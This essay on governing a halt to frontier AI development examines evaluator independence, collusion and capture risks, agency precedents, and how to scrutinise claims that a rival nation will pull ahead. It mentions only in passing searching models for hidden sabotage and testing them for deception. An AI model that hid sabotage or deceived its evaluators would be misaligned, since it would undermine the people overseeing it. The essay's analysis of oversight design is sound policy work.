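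The developer may also approach the evaluator before the evaluator has found anything to hide. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extended Tirole's model to cases where the worker pays the supervisor to stop looking. It found that the employer can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information at a low cost. That may not hold for AI, because a search for hidden sabotage can take weeks and find nothing. A panel could reduce the risk by fixing a minimum list of tests in advance, although a lazy evaluator could still do them badly.

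### Dividing the work between two evaluators

Splitting supervision is one way to make each report less valuable to the developer. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models several regulators, none assumed to be public-spirited, who each monitor part of what a firm does. A regulator who doesn't know what the others have found can't tell how much its silence is worth to the firm. It therefore has to ask for a modest bribe to be sure the firm will accept, and the government can keep it honest with a smaller reward. This result is proved for a model and depends on the regulators not colluding with each other.

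A simple example shows how much the evaluators' independence matters. Suppose a model ought to fail, two evaluators must both approve it, and the developer has a 20 per cent chance of swaying each one. If the evaluators are independent, the developer has a 4 per cent chance of swaying both (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If their errors have a correlation *r*, perhaps because they share a funder, the chance is 0.04 + *r* × 0.2 × 0.8.

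| Correlation | Chance that the developer sways both | Chance of swaying one after swaying the other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, half the benefit of the second evaluator is lost. The correlation could come from a shared funder, but also from evaluators having trained in the same laboratory, relying on the same data from the developer, or answering to a minister who can dismiss both of their directors. Nobody seems to have measured it for real AI evaluators. One rough test would be to give both evaluators the same models with planted flaws and see whether they miss the same flaws, though this would reveal only shared blind spots, not shared loyalties.

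Requiring two approvals also makes it easier to block a sound model. If each of two independent evaluators has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing one, at least one evaluator will refuse it 19 per cent of the time. A developer must sway both to win approval, whereas an opponent of AI who wants to prolong the halt needs to sway only one. The panel should therefore be able to send a split result to a third evaluator.

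### The return of the Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. Investigators blamed an automated flight-control system, MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both reviewed Boeing's changes and decided when the plane could return. Congress had removed promoting aviation from the agency's main duties in 1996, after another crash, but the agency still relied heavily on Boeing's engineers.

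The FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX in November 2020, provided that airlines changed the flight-control system and met new training requirements. A month later, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Releases Committee’s FAA Investigation Report* (2020) stated that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" a simulator test of how quickly pilots react when MCAS fails. Investigators had heard from more than 50 whistleblowers and reviewed over 15,000 pages of documents.

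According to Fox 5 New York's *737 Max*, one of those whistleblowers, an FAA safety inspector, described Boeing representatives watching the test and advising the pilots. The investigators, quoted in WNYC's *Senate Report Faults FAA And Boeing For Failures In Review*, believed that the FAA and Boeing had wanted to confirm an old assumption about pilots' reactions and had "established a pre-determined outcome". A pilot who knows what to do before the fault appears will react faster than a surprised crew with passengers on board, so the coached test provided little evidence of how quickly a real crew would react.

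The FAA replied that the report contained "a number of unsubstantiated allegations" and defended its review, according to DW's *Boeing 737 Max cockpit testing criticized*. Boeing said it took the findings seriously. Accounts also differ on when the test happened. Anchorage Daily News' *Boeing ‘inappropriately coached’ FAA test pilots during review of 737 Max* (2020) dates it to July 2019, four months after the second crash, but the passage that WNYC quotes puts it more than a year after that crash. But VOA's *Boeing 'Inappropriately Coached' Pilots in 737 MAX Testing, US Senate Report Says* notes that the report came from the committee's Republican staff. A Republican administration was running the FAA, so party politics is an unlikely motive, and the allegation seems credible but unproven.

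This doesn't mean the plane should have stayed on the ground, since the test was one part of a 20-month review. European and Canadian regulators did their own reviews and cleared the plane in January 2021, with some extra requirements. Europe is home to Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, so its regulator had no obvious reason to favor Boeing. Its approval is better evidence of the plane's safety than another FAA test would have been.

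AI evaluators will often need a developer's computers and engineers, much as the FAA needed Boeing's. The developer's staff could set up the equipment, answer written questions, and leave the room before the test begins. The evaluator should log who was present and what they said, and should protect employees who object, since Senate investigators found that the FAA retaliated against whistleblowers.

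### The Gulf of Mexico drilling halt

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, leased offshore drilling sites to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and enforced safety rules. It brought in roughly $13 billion a year, so an inspector who stopped a rig also delayed income for the service's own revenue office. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that some of the service's staff had accepted gifts from oil companies and partied with their employees.

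On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest offshore oil spill in US history. In May the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended deepwater drilling and ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service. A federal court threw out the suspension, and Salazar issued a new one in July, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. lifts moratorium on deep-water drilling in Gulf of Mexico* (2010).

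The court also objected to how the department had used its own experts. A safety report to the president implied that outside engineers had endorsed the six-month halt, but they had reviewed only other recommendations, and several complained. The inspector general later traced the misleading text to edits by White House staff and found no proof that anyone had intended to deceive. Here a decision-maker had overstated the evaluators' support for a halt, which suggests that keeping the two roles apart can protect companies too.

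Salazar lifted the new halt on 12 October, seven weeks before it was due to expire. He said the risks of deepwater drilling would never disappear but that the department had significantly reduced them, according to L'Observateur's *Offshore Drilling Moratorium Lifted* (2010). He believed new drilling rules and the industry's own safety strategies had made the ban unnecessary, according to JURIST's *US government lifts deepwater drilling moratorium* (2010). Michael Bromwich, the head of the drilling regulator, had held eight public forums around the country and sent Salazar a report with recommendations on 1 October.

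Salazar was also under heavy pressure. A federal report estimated that the halt had temporarily eliminated 8,000 to 12,000 jobs in the Gulf region, according to WBUR's *Obama Administration Lifts Drilling Moratorium* (2010). Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana, a Democrat like the president, was blocking his nominee for budget director until drilling resumed. Daly (2010), in *Obama Administration Lifts Deepwater Drilling Ban*, noted that midterm elections were less than a month away and that a judge was considering another challenge to the halt. Peter Lehner, head of the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, called the decision premature because nobody yet knew what had caused the disaster, according to NRDC's *Feds Lift Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010). The president's commission on the spill published its findings three months later.

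It is hard to say whether this was capture, because the same evidence fits a sincere decision that happened to be convenient. The companies couldn't drill until each had shown that it could promptly obtain equipment to contain a blowout, according to the Department of the Interior's *Salazar: Deepwater Drilling May Resume*. The department approved the first new deepwater well of the affected kind at the end of February 2011, after the industry had built a containment system. Lifting the halt early did less harm than it might have, because a separate safety condition still applied to every permit. The charters in the Sanders-Casar bill could provide similar protection if the pause ended too soon.

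The break-up was unfinished when the halt ended. A separate revenue office had opened on 1 October, but leasing and safety stayed together in a renamed bureau for another year. Separation also didn't quickly produce a strong safety regulator. In 2016 Congress's audit office found that the new safety bureau had made limited progress in restructuring and still relied on investigation procedures from before the spill. An agency relieved of a conflicting job has a better reason to do its work, but it still needs the skill and staff to do it.

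### What separation costs

The most obvious drawback of adding a second evaluator is delay. Suppose half of the models submitted for approval are unsafe, and that approving an unsafe one causes 20 billion dollars of damage on average. Going from one evaluator to two independent ones reduces the chance that an unsafe model is approved from 20 to 4 per cent, which prevents an average of 1.6 billion dollars of damage per application. If the evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the saving is only 0.8 billion. If the second evaluation adds two weeks, the hypothetical developer loses about 0.9 billion. On these made-up figures, the second evaluation is worth the delay if the evaluators are independent, but not if their errors are this correlated. The evaluators could avoid most of the delay by working at the same time, if the developer had enough staff to help both.

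Separate agencies also fail to share what they know. In 2010 The Wall Street Journal reported that Department of Agriculture graders at an Iowa egg farm had noticed dirt and insects but had not told the FDA, which was responsible for the eggs' safety. The farm recalled about 380 million eggs that summer after a salmonella outbreak. An AI evaluator that sees a model behave oddly during a coding test might likewise not report it if another body were responsible for testing for deception. A statute can require agencies to report such signs, but staff who seldom meet will still miss some of them.

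After an accident, the panel could say it had relied on the evaluator, and the evaluator could say it had only answered the questions it was given. If there are two evaluators, each might also do less because it expects the other to catch mistakes. Signed findings would make it harder for the panel and the evaluators to shift blame. Each evaluator would sign a statement of what the model did in each test, and the panel would sign a statement that the conditions for lifting the halt are met.

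*Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) models the effects of splitting power between two regulators. In the model, the split makes production less efficient, but it also reduces what the firm gains from its private information and makes it harder to renegotiate a deal later. A government may want that difficulty during a halt. If ministers promise strict conditions after an accident, they will face pressure to soften them a year later, and two bodies are harder to persuade than one.

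### The US testing centre

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, is part of the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is the industry's main contact in the government, helps companies develop voluntary standards, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security.

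The centre also has a promotional role. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed supporting the adoption of AI throughout the US economy first among the centre's areas of focus, followed by shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". A finding that an American model was too dangerous to use would set back both aims. The centre also has expertise and access to models. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. NIST announced that the centre had also renegotiated older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives. A minister can therefore change the terms on which it tests.

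Companies take part voluntarily and could withdraw if they disliked the centre's findings, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The centre also leads a testing taskforce that includes the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. These agencies can run classified tests that few others could, but they also want more capable systems for themselves.

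The centre is weak as well as conflicted. Its budget is 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The director it hired in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. On 24 November it released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) as draft guidance for public comment. "Uplift" usually means how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something, such as make a weapon. Guidance on testing is useful, but it doesn't replace published results on particular models.

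The centre has recently been reporting informally to a White House office. Some people argue that this could bring it more attention and money, according to ABC News, which is plausible for such a small body. But the White House is also the country's most powerful promoter of AI. Its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, presents AI as a race: "We intend to win". If the same office influenced both the centre and the head of a Department of Artificial Intelligence, the judgements of the evaluator and the decision-maker would be closely correlated, even though the two were formally separate.

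Not all the proposed reforms would help. A bill that the House Science Committee (2026) published in June would establish a similar centre in law, making it harder to abolish. However, the centre would remain under the commerce secretary, whose department exists largely to help American business. A plan for the Super Intelligence Force could let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body might write technically better standards than officials could, and could serve well enough for everyday products. But it should have no part in a decision on a halt, because its members would be setting the tests that determine whether they can resume their own work.

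The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse outside AI developers to accredit and fund evaluators. This would separate evaluators from developers, but not necessarily from the government that appoints the clearinghouse's leaders.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is closer to a pure evaluator. It says it researches the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, tests safeguards, and is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That department also wants a bigger British technology industry. The institute also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, which may help it understand the company's models but would look awkward if it had to fail one.

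Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how fragile its access is. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned only after 17 days. Because a foreign evaluator answers to a different government, it could provide an independent check on lifting an American halt, as European regulators did for the 737 MAX, but only if the statute guaranteed it access. Otherwise a White House that expected a bad report could ask companies not to cooperate.

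Cavanaugh and Camilleri also propose that the institute help British AI-testing firms grow and win government contracts. They acknowledge that this would need a conscious decision to widen its remit. More evaluators would be valuable, since there are so few. But the institute would then be promoting firms whose work it might have to criticise, so another part of the government should promote them instead.

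The AI Security Institute is moving closer to the people who would decide whether to lift a halt. In September its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked the institute to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). He also offered the institute's expertise to companies that want independent evaluations, and the institute will publish draft international standards.

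This closeness has clear advantages while no halt exists, because a prime minister who doesn't understand the tests will ignore them. It would be more of a problem under a halt, when someone who had advised ministers to resume development would find it hard to publish a result that proved the advice wrong. An adviser to the decision-makers should therefore give up any role in the evaluations, and the institute should have a standing duty to publish its findings without waiting for a prime minister's permission.

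### Where the jobs could go under a halt

| Body | Promotes AI | Tests AI | Role in lifting a halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House | Yes | No, but the US centre reports to it informally | Could press the regulator or sign a repeal |
| CAISSI | Yes | Yes, if companies agree | None at present |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its department does | Yes, if companies agree | None at present |
| Department of Artificial Intelligence (proposed) | Not in the sponsors' summary | Would review models | Would set the rules and grant charters |

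The Commerce Department, as a promoter of the industry, should take part as a witness. It could tell the panel on the record what the halt costs exporters, with its figures attached, but it should not choose the evaluators, fund them or see their drafts. The Sanders-Casar bill would keep promotion separate if the new department had no duty to help the industry grow. The department would still both test models and make the decisions unless it left model reviews to someone else.

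CAISI could do those reviews if Congress removed its promotional aims, gave it the power to demand access, and let it publish without clearance from the commerce secretary. Protecting its director from dismissal would be harder. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that a president may dismiss the sole head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. The same might apply to the sole director of an AI testing agency within the executive branch.

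Congress could instead create an evaluator that answers to it, as the Government Accountability Office does. The head of that office serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that this official may not carry out executive functions because Congress can remove him. An evaluator on the same model could therefore test and report but not lift the halt. It would need secure facilities and a legal right to see classified test results, which intelligence agencies would probably resist. Members of Congress could also pressure it through its budget, so it would work best alongside an evaluator in the executive branch, with neither able to edit the other's report.

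## Testing the claim that a rival will get ahead

A party that wants a halt lifted can accept an evaluator's findings, agree that frontier AI is dangerous, and still argue that the halt must end because a rival country or company will otherwise get ahead. This argument, the race claim, is hard for a panel to judge because most of the relevant facts concern rivals' models, and the agencies that know most about those models keep much of what they know secret.

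### The claim at its strongest

President Trump has made the claim repeatedly. When a reporter in Ireland asked him on 13 September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he replied that he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). He also suggested that winning would help deal with the technology's risks. At the United Nations nine days later, he said that America was leading China "by a lot", Roll Call reported. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026).

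The strongest argument for the claim goes further than these remarks. AI already helps to build its successors, so a small lead could grow by itself. A country that stopped for a year might fall behind a rival that was improving faster, and might never catch up. The rival might also be less careful. A government that censors its press could hide a serious accident, and its companies might face no outside evaluators. A halt would then leave the danger in place while putting less careful developers in the lead.

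Someone who accepts all this could still support a halt that bound both countries. Casar told reporters that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would require the new department to work with the State Department to pursue one. Kratsios, however, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reported that he wanted countries to make their own rules instead. A government that turns down an agreement and then cites the lack of one as a reason to resume is citing a problem it helped create. But Kratsios was rejecting global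 bodies, which leaves room for a deal between two governments.

### How the claim can start a race

Many of the people who claim that a rival will get ahead benefit if they are believed. A developer that persuades a panel to lift a halt because of China can resume development without showing that its models are safe, and military agencies want more capable systems for their own use. They may all be sincere, but nobody can use domestic evidence to refute a claim about a secret foreign laboratory, so the claim is especially useful to a company whose own safety evidence is weak.

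The claim can also cause the race it describes. If American officials say that the winner takes everything, Chinese officials have a reason to speed up, and American officials can then cite Chinese progress as proof that they were right.

Suppose two governments each value the outcome at 10 if both stop and 4 if both race. Racing alone is worth 8, because it brings a lead but still risks a disaster, and stopping alone is worth 0. A government then does better to stop if it thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that the other will stop too. If it puts the chance at 70 per cent, stopping is worth 7 on average and racing 6.8. At 60 per cent, stopping is worth 6 and racing 6.4. A few speeches about winning could easily lower the other side's estimate by that much. If racing alone were worth 12, though, each government would do better to race however much it trusted the other. People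 who disagree about the race claim may therefore be disagreeing about how much a lead is worth compared with the danger that both countries share.

Chinese officials say they oppose a race. On 23 September Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, urged countries to avoid strategic misjudgement and an arms race in military AI, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also criticised exclusive technology blocs that force others to pick sides. In November he warned the Security Council against "overstretching the concept of national security" and "erecting technological barriers", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) thought Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" compared badly even with Xi Jinping's position.

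China also has an interest in removing the "technological barriers", which presumably include American limits on selling it advanced chips, because their removal would help it catch up. Neither speech, as Xinhua reported it, included an offer to slow Chinese development. A panel should therefore treat such statements as a reason to ask China for a commitment, not as evidence that it has made one.

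Chinese suspicion could also limit what an American halt achieves. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites Chinese experts who believe that Americans on both sides of the argument about slowing AI want to contain China. The experts were not officials, but if the Chinese government shares their view, it may take an American proposal for a joint halt as a trick.

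### Questions a panel can check

"China will win" is too vague to check. A panel can ask the claim's supporters for evidence on the narrower points below, and can give the claim little weight if they have none.

| Question | Evidence to demand | Possible source without a stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How large is the lead? | The same tests on both countries' best models, with a range for unreleased ones | University groups or foreign institutes that developers don't pay |
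| How fast would the rival catch up? | Its past progress, chip supply and dependence on American work | Academic economists, trade and energy statisticians |
| Has the rival stopped too? | Inspection reports, power use at known data centres | International inspectors, an allied country's analysts |
| What does the lead buy? | A named capability, a date, and a plan for using it | Cleared scientists with no contracts that depend on the answer |

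Few of these sources are perfectly neutral. An allied country may want access to American models, for example, and the Pentagon may be one of the biggest customers of a company that sells satellite photographs. The conflict-of-interest rules for panel members should also apply to the people who supply this evidence.

### How large the lead is

Americans have badly overestimated a rival's strength before. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and then launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In 1958 US intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 long-range missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

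In August 1960 the intelligence agencies disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have ready by the middle of 1961. The Air Force expected about 200, the CIA about 150, and the Army and Navy about 50. In September 1961 a new estimate, based partly on photographs from new spy satellites, put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. Historians now think there were about four. The United States had dozens, so it was ahead.

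The agencies' estimates matched their interests fairly well. The Air Force would operate most of the new American missiles, while the Army and Navy were competing with it for money. Even the lowest estimate was more than ten times too high, so a panel that heard both sides and chose a middle figure would have been badly wrong. None of the agencies could count missiles across such a huge country until they had satellites. President Eisenhower had doubted the gap, partly because of secret photographs from spy planes, but he could not show them to the public without revealing the flights.

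Analysts can also underestimate a rival. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a CIA report named mid-1953 as the most likely date for one. A panel that remembered only the missile gap might dismiss a true warning.

Current estimates of America's lead in AI vary considerably. Trump said America leads "by a lot" but gave no number. *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026), a summary of a Reuters report, cites an estimate that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. Early in 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap may have narrowed since then, or the two figures may measure different things.

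A panel can measure this lead more easily than Eisenhower's analysts could count missiles. Chinese developers let people download many of their best models, so a university can test them without permission. Unreleased models are harder to compare. American developers could show theirs to an evaluator in confidence, but a panel would have to guess how capable the Chinese ones are. The panel should ask for a range of estimates and the reasoning behind each end.

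The panel should also ask everyone who gives an estimate to forecast the gap six months ahead and publish the forecasts. If an agency has wrongly predicted three times that China would draw level by the summer, the panel can take that record into account when the agency predicts it again.

### How fast the rival would catch up

The lead that remains after a halt depends on how fast the rival works during it. If the lead is *L* months, the halt lasts *H* months and the rival works at a fraction *r* of its usual pace, the remaining lead is *L* − *r* × *H* months. The table shows the remaining lead after a six-month halt.

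| Lead when the halt begins | Rival keeps its usual pace | Rival slows to half its usual pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 3 months behind | Level |
| 7 months | 1 month ahead | 4 months ahead |

On these figures, the race claim is much stronger if the 90-day estimate is right. But the rival's pace matters about as much as the lead, and there is good reason to expect that pace to fall during a halt. A country that is behind can copy published methods, train its models on the answers of better ones and avoid approaches that have already failed. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy and must do more expensive exploration of its own, which may slow it considerably. Nobody knows by how much, since no leading country has stopped.

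A halt could also speed up the rival. American companies would need fewer chips for training, so chip makers would look for other customers. If the government then relaxed its limits on sales to China, the rival could buy the chips it needs to catch up. A chip maker could lobby one office for those sales while warning another about Chinese progress. A panel should ask the Commerce Department, on the record, which export licences it has granted since the halt began.

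An American developer that keeps working may also speed up any rival that can steal its results, in which case a halt would set the leader back less than it seems. An outside team that tried to break into each developer's systems would provide better evidence on theft than security agencies, the obvious source, or the developers themselves, who have a reason to play down their own weaknesses.

### Whether the rival has stopped too

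The claim that a rival will get ahead has a precedent in the nuclear test moratorium. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing by early November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, with no inspections and no binding agreement. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. It carried out roughly 50 more tests by early November, including the largest human-made explosion ever. Preparing so many tests takes months, so Soviet scientists had evidently been getting ready during the talks.

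The United States resumed underground tests about two weeks after the first Soviet test, but took nearly eight months, until April 1962, to begin a new series in the atmosphere. Kennedy, by then president, said the country would never again offer "an uninspected moratorium". He also thought a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for experiments that might never happen. AI developers would have the same problem during a halt, because researchers who could not train models could take other jobs, perhaps abroad.

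America kept its lead despite the setback. By later estimates, it had about 22,000 nuclear warheads in 1961, while the Soviet Union had about 2,500. A lead of three or seven months in AI offers much less protection. Secret training would also be harder to notice than a nuclear explosion, which scientists can often detect from thousands of kilometres away.

How hard it is to hide a training run depends mostly on its size. A run of 10^25 operations, the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill, would occupy 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about a month. With cooling, they would draw around 14 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres could supply, so a company could probably hide the run. A run 100 times as large would occupy 100,000 such chips for more than nine months and use as much power as a small city. Satellite images could show the building and its cooling equipment, but not whether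 the chips were training a new model or running an old one. Newer chips would need less time and power for the same work.

Distinguishing the two would require access to the chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check a sample of chips against the company's account of what it had trained. This would require secure chips and a government willing to admit inspectors, and it would miss any chips the government hadn't declared. A panel should therefore ask how large a training run could be kept secret, and whether a run of that size could close the gap. If it couldn't, imperfect inspection may be good enough.

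The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that they had discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, Borenstein and Peltz reported. That would be useful after an accident, but Washington could not use it to find out whether a Chinese laboratory was training a model. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would come closer to providing that information.

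Trade pressure might work on companies even without a treaty. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, calls for every country to halt the most dangerous capabilities and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. A Chinese developer that hoped to sell in Europe would then have a reason to comply, but a military laboratory would not, so a panel should ask about the two separately.

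### What the lead buys

Arguments for keeping a lead in AI often rest on how important the technology is. Trump told the UN that AI would be "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Even if he is right, a technology can change the world without giving the first country to develop it a permanent advantage. Britain led the industrial revolution by decades, and the United States still overtook it. The argument that AI will be different depends on how much AI can speed up its own development, and a panel should ask for measurements of that.

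A dispute over nuclear testing in 1995 shows how a government can examine such a claim. The United States had not tested a weapon since 1992, and President Clinton had to decide what kind of permanent ban to seek. China was still testing, and France had announced that it would resume. Officials in the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories wanted the treaty to allow small explosions. The proposed limits ranged from a few pounds of TNT equivalent to about 500 tons, and supporters argued that without such tests America's weapons might become unreliable.

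The Energy Department asked JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances who advise the government, to study the matter. The physicist Sidney Drell led the team, which included experienced weapons designers. The team asked what designers could learn about the existing weapons from tests of different sizes that they could not learn another way, and did not debate whether testing was good for the country in general.

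JASON reported in early August that the United States could have high confidence in the weapons it planned to keep, and that very small tests would add little to that confidence. Tests of about 500 tons could help check a weapon rebuilt years later, but only if they continued indefinitely, so a treaty that allowed them for just a few years would provide little of the benefit. On 11 August Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on nuclear tests of any size.

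It is hard to say how much JASON's report contributed to the ban. The directors of the weapons laboratories also accepted the ban, and the administration had promised them a large programme of experiments and computer simulations in place of tests. Clinton kept the option of leaving the treaty if the country could no longer vouch for an essential weapon. Still, the report made it difficult for supporters of small tests to rely on general appeals to national security, because experts with security clearances had examined the details and found the benefits modest.

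A panel on AI could use the same method. If a general testified that the country must stay ahead, the panel would ask which capability he needed, when he expected to have it, and what would go wrong if it came six months later. If he wanted a model that could find weaknesses in an enemy's air defences, the panel could ask how long the armed forces would take to start using it. If the answer was three years, a six-month halt might matter less than the speed of military purchasing.

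The answers would also limit what the claim can justify. A need for better cyber defence supports an exception for that work, but not letting every developer train a more capable chatbot. A narrow exception would be hard to enforce, though, because the same general-purpose model may serve both purposes.

### Judging secret evidence

Much of the best evidence on a rival will come from intercepted messages, spies and classified tests. An agency can't publish all of it without losing its sources. But an agency that shows the evidence only to people it trusts can also hide the weak parts. The risk is greater because Jay Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, also helps lead Trump's AI task force, so he could shape both the estimate of China's progress and the advice to the president on how to respond.

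Some panel members should hold security clearances and have the right to see the original reports as well as the agency's summary. Three cleared members on a panel of nine could check one another. The government should start clearing them when the halt begins, because the process can take many months and an agency could use a delay to keep out a member it doesn't want. Agencies with a stake in the decision should not have the final say on whether a clearance is refused. If an agency won't show its evidence even to the cleared members, the panel should give that evidence no weight. The panel might then ignore a true warning, but otherwise any agency could end a halt by claiming to have secret evidence.

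JASON's later history shows why it matters who pays and selects such experts. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, stopped funding the group after it refused to accept new members DARPA had chosen. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract, and JASON had to find another sponsor. A halt statute should fund the panel's cleared experts for the whole halt and let a body such as the National Academy of Sciences select them.

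A second assessment team can look at the same secret evidence and reach its own conclusion, but the choice of members matters as much as access to the evidence. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outsiders known as Team B review its evidence on Soviet strategic forces. The organisers chose people who already thought the agency was too complacent. Team B found a greater threat than the agency had, and later evidence showed that many of its claims were exaggerated. For example, it found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one anyway.

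For AI, the panel rather than the agency should choose the second team and include people who disagreed about China before seeing the evidence. The two teams should write their estimates before they meet. If one expects the rival to catch up in four months and the other in fourteen, the panel can ask which facts explain the difference. A second team takes time and exposes secrets to more people, so it makes more sense for a decision to lift the whole halt than for every charter.

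The cleared members should write, or at least check, a summary for the public. JASON published its conclusions in 1995 while the full report stayed secret. US intelligence agencies published a summary of their secret estimate on Iraq's weapons in October 2002, before the invasion. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version had dropped many of the caveats, which made the agencies sound more certain than they were. A summary on AI should keep the range of the estimate, the degree of confidence and any dissent. A sentence such as "The lead is between three and nine months, and one of the two teams has low confidence in the lower figure" would give away very little to a spy.

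### The NSA's request for a pause

Security agencies can also want a halt. In December 2026 news organisations reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked AI developers to pause research on cryptography. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

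Faisal (2026) reports in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the NSA also wanted the companies to limit further research to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei could not determine whether all the companies had complied, but 杨 reports that all three had, with Anthropic stopping in October and Google in November.

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that the NSA is now considering wider restrictions. According to 杨, they could include security clearances for researchers and a rule requiring companies to show the agency any major codebreaking discovery first. Reuters could not confirm whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

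The security expert Christopher Soghoian raised the race claim as an objection, saying that foreign companies could do the same research without restriction and that nobody can monopolise a mathematical discovery. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) pointed out that American laboratories "are not the only research labs". The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. They also argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. The statement did not mention a pause.

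The objection is plausible. If Chinese models are 90 days behind and Anthropic stopped for almost two months, the pause may already have used up about two-thirds of the lead. But it isn't certain that Chinese laboratories are working on the same problem or that the general gap applies to codebreaking. The NSA's worry about theft is also plausible. If a Chinese laboratory would need two years to find the weaknesses on its own but only a week to steal them, stopping the work could protect the lead. In the meantime, everyone who relies on the weaker encryption needs to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027.

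The companies want to continue their research, and the NSA, which breaks codes, might like to be the first to hear of new weaknesses. The arrangement is also hard for outsiders to judge. VandeHei describes the NSA's reviews of unreleased models as "like a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models without explaining why it keeps this quiet. He still considers the administration's handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive, and the NSA has expertise that few other agencies can match.

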